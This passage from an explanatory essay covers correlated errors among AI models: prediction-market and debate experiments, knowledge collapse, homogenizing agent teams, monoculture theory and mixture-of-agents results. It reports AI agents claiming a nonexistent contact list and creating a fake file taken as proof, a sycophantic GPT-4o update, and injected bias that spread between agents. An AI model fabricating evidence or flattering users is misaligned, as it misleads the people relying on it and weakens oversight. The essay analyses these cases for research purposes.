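| Different temperatures | 0.60 → 0.45 | 70.4% → 66.0% |

At these correlations, ten traders provide about as much information as two independent ones. At a temperature of 1.5, the correlation between copies fell to 0.21, but accuracy also fell, to 62%. The error bars on accuracy are several points wide, so neither the gain from roles nor the loss from higher temperature is certain. The loss is plausible, though, because randomness makes errors less alike partly by adding new ones.

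Roles worked better here than in the panels of simulated doctors, where different specialties barely lowered the correlation. One possible reason is that telling a model to be sceptical changes how it weighs an answer, but assigning it a specialty such as cardiology gives it no new medical knowledge.

The correlation of 0.40 between models from different families, measured when they answered separately, overstates the benefit of mixing only two models in a market. In a market of five Llama traders and five Qwen traders, 20 of the 45 pairs are still copies of the same model, with a correlation of about 0.6. The average over all pairs is then about 0.49, and the ten traders are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, compared with 1.6 for ten copies of Llama. Without accuracy figures for the mixed market, it is also unknown whether the lower correlation would have produced better answers.

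### Betting against arguing

The benefit of a group also depends on how its members combine their answers. Begin and colleagues compared the market with a debate, in which ten copies of Llama each gave an answer with reasons, then read one another's reasons and answered again. They replaced more and more of the honest copies with malicious ones, which bet on the wrong answer in the market or argued for it in the debate. An honest copy working alone was right 70.2% of the time.

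| Honest copies | Malicious copies | Market | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better when at least half the copies were honest, and worse when most were malicious. The difference is clearest with nine malicious copies. Begin and colleagues suggest that misleading arguments spread faster than the honest copies could correct them. Arguing is also free, whereas a trader has to pay to move the price, and pays more the further it moves.

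A single honest copy would have done better than the group in every case but one. More participants help only if most are trustworthy or the method of combining answers limits the damage from those that aren't.

The market was much more accurate when malicious traders skipped any bet where the right answer already cost more than 65 cents. With eight malicious traders, accuracy rose from 55% to 77%. Begin and colleagues imposed this rule, though they describe the traders as deterring themselves. A real attacker with plenty of money might keep betting.

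### Models that learn from one another's output

Diversity may matter more when models learn from each other over time. Developers increasingly train models on other models' output, and a model trained repeatedly on its own output tends to get worse, because information it loses in one round is missing from its training text in the next. Hodel and West (2025) tested whether a population of different models would degrade less in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*.

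The researchers started with identical copies of a small language model and split a fixed amount of text from Wikipedia among 1, 2, 4 or 16 of them. Each copy trained on its share, then wrote continuations of real passages. They pooled and shuffled everything the models had written, divided it equally among them again, and repeated the process for ten rounds. After each round, they measured how well the models predicted real text.

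When the data is split among 16 models, each learns from only a sixteenth of the text, so a single model trained on everything did best at first. But it deteriorated quickly, and in experiments longer than about three rounds, a larger population had the better average. Over all ten rounds, four models did best. The 16 models started badly but improved, and when the researchers extended the experiment to 20 rounds, the best number of models kept rising.

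The pattern held for two model families, OPT and GPT-2. The single-model population collapsed faster with larger models, which increased the advantage of diversity. Adding 10% of real text in each round also helped, but less than diversity did.

Hodel and West suggest that different models correct one another's errors, but their main experiment can't fully rule out a simpler explanation. A model given a sixteenth of the text also gets about a sixteenth as much training per round, so it may drift more slowly from its sound starting point whatever the other models do. The largest models had about 350 million parameters, far fewer than commercial systems. The experiment also varied the text the models learned from, not their preference target, so it is more direct evidence for keeping training data varied than for varying the ratings.

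### Agents that talk their way to agreement

The models in that experiment never saw one another's work while they were writing. Agents that work as a team usually do. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied teams that scored a piece of work, read one another's comments and scored it again, for five rounds. They used three measures of how alike the agents became:

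- Conformity means that the agents' scores move closer together.
- Polarisation means that the average score moves towards one end of the scale.
- Inertia means that the average changes less from one round to the next.

Suppose four reviewers give a program 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 5, then 3, 4, 4 and 5, then 4, 4, 4 and 5. The scores converge, the average rises from 3.5 to 4 to 4.25, and the second rise is smaller than the first. Most teams in the study showed all three patterns, and in most settings the variance of the scores fell by at least half.

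None of this is necessarily bad. If the reviewer who gave a 2 had misread the program, the team was right to move towards a higher score. The measures don't account for who is right, so Ganesh and colleagues looked for harm separately in three tasks.

In the first task, one agent wrote code and four others reviewed it. Teamwork reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But among programs the reviewers considered ready to use, some kinds of flaw became more common with each round. Several models let through the same kinds of flaw, including one that allows an attacker to redirect a website's visitors to another address.

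In the hiring task, four agents rated 8,000 made-up résumés, and the researchers told one agent to favour stereotypical candidates for two rounds. The other agents picked up the bias and kept it after the instruction ended. In the third task, agents reviewed 1,950 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and the gap in scores between research areas widened over the rounds. The wider gap could be unfair to some areas, although discussion might also bring out real differences in quality.

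The same kinds of failure persisted when Ganesh and colleagues gave different models to the writer and the reviewers, to the four hiring agents, and to the roles in peer review. They attribute this to blind spots that model families share. That explanation fits the coding task well, since a reviewing model from another company won't report a flaw it also overlooks.

It fits the hiring task less well. There, the bias came from an instruction to one agent, and agents running on other models adopted it after reading that agent's assessments. Interaction seems to have been enough to spread the bias. The agents in every mixed team in the study interacted, so the results don't show how well different models would do if they judged the work separately.

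### Answering before seeing the others

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) prepared for the Australian government, makes the same distinction. It describes two ways a group of agents can reach a false consensus. Agents may share a mistake from the start because they have similar models, training or prompts, or they may start with different answers and give way to the majority because training has made them agreeable.

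If the framework is right about agreeableness, preference training could make models fail together even if they initially make quite different mistakes. Raters who reward an assistant for agreeing with its user may also be training it to agree with other agents.

One remedy is blind voting, in which each agent gives its first answer without seeing the others'. Reid and colleagues also recommend varying the order in which agents contribute, so that the same one doesn't always set the direction. To see how much this can help, suppose five agents each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the majority decides. Their mistakes might all be unrelated, or all five might share a misconception about 20 questions in every 100 and make unrelated mistakes on the rest.

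| How the agents vote | Unrelated mistakes | 20 shared mistakes in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All vote blind | 84% correct | 79% correct |
| Each later agent copies the first half the time | 73% correct | 72% correct |
| Each later agent always copies the first | 70% correct | 70% correct |

When agents copy one another, the group loses most of the benefit of having five agents, whether or not they share mistakes. Voting blind, without seeing each other's answers, restores that benefit only for mistakes that differ between agents. With the shared misconception, even a thousand agents voting blind could not be right on more than 80% of questions. A group therefore needs members that differ and a way of voting that preserves those differences.

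This helps explain why the experiments seem to disagree. The students' programs never communicated, so voting removed most of their failures despite the shared faults. The mixed teams in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* communicated in every round, so one agent's bias could spread to the others. Where models from different families had the same blind spot, no voting method could have removed it.

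Keeping agents apart has a drawback, because one of them may know something the others need. In the betting-market experiments, debate among mostly honest copies did slightly better than a single copy. A group can get some of the benefits of both independence and discussion by voting blind first, then discussing, and checking any large shift towards agreement. Reid and colleagues also suggest having one agent argue against the majority and limiting how much of the earlier discussion the agents see.

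Even a mixed group may need an outsider to end a false consensus. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 claimed to have a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. Claude Sonnet, asked to find the list, created an empty file with a convincing name, and the other agents took the file as proof. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Blind voting would have done little, since the error spread through a shared file. A label showing who created the file, and from what source, might have stopped the error sooner.

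### What no extra model can supply

Even models that never communicate can fail together if they learned from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) asks how far developers can avoid this when they have only one dataset. The goal is to train several models that are each accurate but rarely all wrong about the same person. This matters, for example, to someone who applies to several banks and needs only one approval.

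Whether mixing systems helps depends on why a model gets a person wrong. If the error comes from chance in training, training again on the same data can help. Suppose 30% of training runs produce a model that rejects a particular good applicant. If ten banks each use a separate run, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. Cohen and colleagues prove a result of this kind for training methods whose outcome depends much more on random choices during training than on which examples are in the data.

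If the data themselves lack the relevant information, more training runs don't help. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group whose finances look risky but who reliably repay, and all ten banks learn from the same past loans. The models can learn about this group only if the data include at least one member:

| Past loans in the shared data | Chance that the group is missing |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% |
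| 2,000 | 14% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |
| 7,000 | 0.09% |

When the group is missing from the data, all ten models may reject its members, and an eleventh may too. Cohen and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in the worst case. Each tenfold reduction in the chance of joint failure requires the same amount of additional data, about 2,300 loans in this example.

Developers can sometimes do better for the average applicant without collecting more data. Under certain conditions, the chance that two models, each trained on half the data, are both wrong is lower than the chance that one model trained on all the data is wrong. This fits Hodel and West's finding that splitting data can help, but the benefit isn't guaranteed for someone from a rare group.

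The theorems concern yes-or-no decisions learned from labelled examples, so they apply to language models only by analogy. But a set of ratings is also a sample and can leave things out. If no accountant rates the tax advice, ten developers who use those ratings are in much the same position as the ten banks.

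## What resilience costs in helpfulness as users rate it

A pharmacist who wants an AI assistant to check doses will sensibly buy the best-rated one. Suppose a hundred pharmacists in a region do this, and the assistant has a fault that will harm one patient at each pharmacy before anyone notices. If one pharmacist used a different assistant, she might spot the disagreement and report it in time to spare everyone. But suppose her assistant is slightly worse overall, and its extra mistakes harm two of her own patients. Her choice would prevent a hundred injuries across the region and cause two, but at her own pharmacy it would prevent only one and cause two, so she has no reason to make it.

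Developers face the same conflict. A company that trains its assistant to match unusual ratings may lose customers to rivals whose assistants people like more, while much of the benefit of variety goes to people who use other companies' products.

### Two firms and one better ranking

Even people who choose the better system sometimes end up worse off. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* describes two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the recruiters make independent mistakes. The firms hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

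For example, suppose three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models Kleinberg and Raghavan study, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Let each wrong pair multiply the probability by 0.5 for a recruiter and by 0.46 for the algorithm. A recruiter then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows how much a firm's hire is worth on average:

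| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both use it and get 123.6 each. They would have got 124.1 each if both had kept their recruiters.

The firm that hires second bears the loss. The firm that hires first gains from the algorithm's accuracy, and its hire is worth 147.2 instead of 142.9. The second firm has to take the next candidate on the same list, who is worth 100.0 on average. With two recruiters, it would have had a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates, and its hire would have been worth 105.4.

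Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever rankings meet two conditions. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the runner-up on that list. A firm that hires second must also do better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because that rival is more likely to leave a good candidate unhired.

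In the proof, the algorithm improves gradually. If it is only as accurate as a recruiter, a firm whose rival uses it does better with its own recruiter. If it is nearly perfect, the firm does better by using it too. At some accuracy in between, the firm does equally well either way. But a firm with a recruiter does worse when its rival uses the algorithm than when its rival uses a recruiter. At that accuracy, two firms that share the algorithm therefore do worse than two firms with recruiters. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than that, both firms prefer to use it, but they are still worse off than if both used recruiters.

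The range of accuracy in which this happens can be narrow. In the example, the algorithm has to put the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, the firms won't both choose it, and above it, they both benefit.

The losses can also be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate a loss of about 4% in one case with three candidates. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under Plackett–Luce, another standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. But if a bad hire can cost a firm more than it brings in, Kleinberg and Raghavan can construct cases where sharing turns an overall gain into a loss.

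Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that firms that each choose selfishly still get at least half of the best possible total value. (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the earlier paper.) The result assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. This bound holds because either other firms have already hired the candidates who provide most of the value in the best arrangement, so the group still has it, or a firm could still get much of that value by switching its source of advice.

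The guarantee can fail if the advice is systematically wrong. Preference training can cause this when raters consistently prefer a common misconception, which makes the wrong answer more likely than the right one.

Still, the theorem about the two firms applies to AI assistants only when their users compete for the same thing, such as staff or a flat.

### How much accuracy variety is worth

People who combine several systems' answers may be better off with less accurate systems, if their errors differ enough. Suppose a hospital averages N forecasts of how many beds it will need. If each forecast has an error variance of σ², the average has the same variance as in the derivation of N_eff:

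σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N

The table compares copies of one system (σ² = 1, ρ = 0.7) with varied systems that are individually less accurate (σ² = 1.3, ρ = 0.4). The last column shows how much more variance than a copy each varied system could have before the varied group lost its advantage.

| Forecasts averaged | Variance, copies | Variance, varied systems | Extra variance allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0% |
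| 2 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 21% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 59% |
| Very many | 0.70 | 0.52 | 75% |

With ten forecasts, the benefit of variety easily outweighs a 30% increase in each system's variance. A person who consults only one system gets the full increase without any benefit from variety, and someone who consults two still does slightly worse with the varied systems.

The correlations are roughly those that Begin and colleagues measured for right and wrong answers, so they may not hold for numerical forecasts. The 0.4 also comes from model families that differ in much more than their preference targets. If different ratings only lowered the correlation between rival systems from 0.40 to 0.35, the variance of each system could rise by 11% with ten systems, or 4% with two, without making their average less accurate. The formula also leaves out constant bias. If every system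 forecasts 20 beds too few, their average will also be 20 beds too low.

### Mixing models, or asking the best one again

Experiments with language models also show how much quality matters. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had several models answer the same request, then gave those answers to further models to write better ones. With open models only, this method scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The test corrects for length and uses a judge based on GPT-4 to compare each answer with a reference answer, so its scores are a rough substitute for users' ratings.

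Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the gain came from using different models in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. They had one model combine six answers, either one from each of six models or all six from the best of them, WizardLM-2-8x22B.

| | Score on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Weakest of the six models, alone | 25.4% |
| Best of the six models, alone | 53.1% |
| One answer from each model, combined | 59.1% |
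| Six answers from the best model, combined | 65.7% |

The mixture beat every model working alone, but combining repeated answers from the best model worked better still.

Li and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between quality and diversity. They compared about 70 combinations of models and settings on each of three tests. An increase of one standard deviation in the models' average accuracy was associated with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, and the same increase in the diversity of their answers with a gain of 1.4 to 2.8 points. Adding a different model therefore helps only if it isn't much worse than the others.

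Mixing models did better when they were about equally good. A Llama model and a Qwen model each answered about 66% of general-knowledge questions correctly. Combining six Qwen answers raised this to 69.0%, combining three from each model raised it to 70.7%, and combining six Llama answers raised it to 71.3%. In another experiment, adding Llama to a pool of 30 Qwen answers improved accuracy by about 2 points, while adding a model that was 5 points weaker reduced it by more than 1.5 points.

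These results are a good reason not to add weak models just for variety. They are less informative about resilience, because the tests measure average quality. Variety matters most in the rare cases when the best model is badly wrong or stops working, when six answers from that model would offer little protection. The tests also used fairly small models that were well behind the leading models by late 2026.

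### The flattering update to ChatGPT

Ratings can also overstate how much helpfulness is lost to variety, because users sometimes prefer a worse answer. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, more sycophantic (too eager to please). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

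The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off". But users had responded well in A/B tests, which give different people different versions, and OpenAI released the update.

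A flattering assistant can win such a test. Suppose 100 people ask about their business plans, 20 of which are bad, and 90% of people give a thumbs-up when their plan is praised but only 40% do when it is criticised. An assistant that praises every plan gets 90 thumbs-ups. An honest one that praises the 80 good plans and criticises the 20 bad ones gets 80, although it gave everyone sound advice and the flattering one misled 20 people. If rival companies all trained their assistants on this rating, anyone with a bad plan who asked another assistant for a second opinion would probably hear more praise.

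A developer that trained for honesty instead would get lower ratings, but its users would lose much less, or even gain. Anyone who judged variety only by ratings would count all ten points as a loss.

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. A fault in one company's target could thus reach a huge number of people at once. The sycophancy incident involved only one company's model, so it doesn't show that rival companies' assistants fail together.

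The GPT-4o rollback also shows an advantage of centralisation. It took 24 hours, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. But users could see that the assistant was flattering them, and they complained. They would be much slower to notice an arithmetic mistake in confident tax advice.

### When competition brings variety back

In some markets, people have their own reasons to avoid the most popular system. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) illustrates this with the word game Scattergories. Players might have to name a fish beginning with S, and they score only if nobody else gives the same answer. If they all ask the same chatbot, they may all write "salmon" and score nothing.

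In a simple case of his mathematical model, two producers each choose between two kinds of product, for which total demand is worth 3 and 2. If both make the same kind, they split its value. Each producer does best for itself by making the more valuable kind 80% of the time, because at that point both kinds earn it an average of 1.8.

| How often each producer makes the more valuable kind | Average total value of the demand they meet |
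|---|---|
| Always | 3.0 |
| 80% of the time (best for each producer) | 3.6 |
| 60% of the time (best overall) | 3.8 |

Competition achieves three quarters of the possible gain from variety. Raghavan proves that, in his model, variety increases with the number of producers and with the penalty for similarity, but never exceeds the level that would be best overall. The total value is always at least half the best possible value.

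He then had six small language models play Scattergories on 25 combinations of letter and category. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 68% of the time. But when enough players used the same model, those using Phi-3.5 scored better, because it could produce a wider range of valid answers. Tests of one model at a time would not have shown this advantage.

Raghavan suggests that Llama's more extensive training on human preferences may have narrowed the range of its answers, but he didn't test this by comparing the models with their versions from before that training. He found that rewording the prompt changed a model's answers much less than switching to another model did. So a player who wants to stand out probably needs a different model.

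This kind of competition helps only where people lose out by getting the same answers as others. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to write homework problems, which are just as useful when another teacher sets the same ones, unless someone publishes the solutions. Similarly, a patient loses nothing when a neighbour gets the same correct medical advice, so the market gives patients no reason to choose an unusual assistant.

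Having more models to choose from may not help either. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, study platforms that choose which model to offer, while users choose the platform that suits them best. In one of their examples, two platforms serve two groups of equal size:

| | Quality for group A | Quality for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Model 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
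| Model 3 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

If only models 1 and 2 exist, each platform offers a different one, and users get an average quality of (0.90 + 0.80)/2, or 0.85. When model 3 appears, both platforms switch to it. Group A gains 0.01, group B loses 0.03, and the average falls to 0.84.

Wei and colleagues also show that platforms can all settle on one model if it is the favourite of a large enough group. Two thirds of users is enough if the model's lead with them is as large as the biggest gap between it and any other model for everyone else. The best-rated model can therefore take over the market even though a third of users would prefer another.

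### Who could pay for variety

Large buyers would gain the most by paying for variety themselves. If the pharmacist with the unusual assistant belonged to a chain that owned 50 of the 100 pharmacies, the chain would avoid 50 injuries and cause two. A national health service would receive nearly all the benefit. Such buyers could require their branches to use different suppliers, or buy a second system to check the first.

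Adding a supplier means another contract, more staff training and possibly a weaker system. Rival companies' models share many errors, so a buyer would do better to test candidate systems on its own cases and compare their mistakes than to assume that different suppliers' systems fail differently. A supplier could also combine varied systems into one product, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt this is feasible.

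Checking only a sample of answers reduces the extra work. Suppose a hospital's assistant answers 10,000 questions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong. A second system with the same error rate rechecks 5% of the answers, and its errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the assistant's. It would recheck a wrong answer about once every two days and catch about 60% of these errors, so it would catch the first one after about three days on average. It would also raise about as many false alarms as it caught errors, and someone at the hospital would have to settle each disagreement. This takes a twentieth of the computing needed to recheck everything, but it can't reveal a mistake that both systems make.

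Buyers also need to know which model they are getting. A clinic might buy symptom checkers from two companies without realising that both run on the same model. Begin and colleagues suggest that prediction markets, some of which now allow automated traders, consider requiring disclosure of the models those traders use. Disclosure takes little effort, but suppliers may object to revealing their business arrangements, and attackers would learn which services share a weakness. It would show which services use the same model, but not whether rival models had learned from the same ratings or from one another's output. To show that, developers would also have to disclose their training data, which they have commercial reasons to keep secret.

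Begin and colleagues also recommend that markets monitor N_eff, but they didn't test whether this would improve a real market. To calculate N_eff, a platform needs many questions with known answers. Suppose two systems each get 30% of questions wrong and the true correlation between their errors is 0.4. A test of 50 questions could easily give an estimate anywhere from 0.15 to 0.65. With 5,000 questions, the range narrows to about 0.37 to 0.43. Rare failures require far larger tests, because a system that fails once in 1,000 questions will fail only about five times in 5,000.

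N_eff is also easy to raise without helping anyone. A very high temperature, for example, raises it but lowers accuracy, as Begin and colleagues found. A platform that rewarded a high N_eff without checking accuracy could therefore reward random mistakes.
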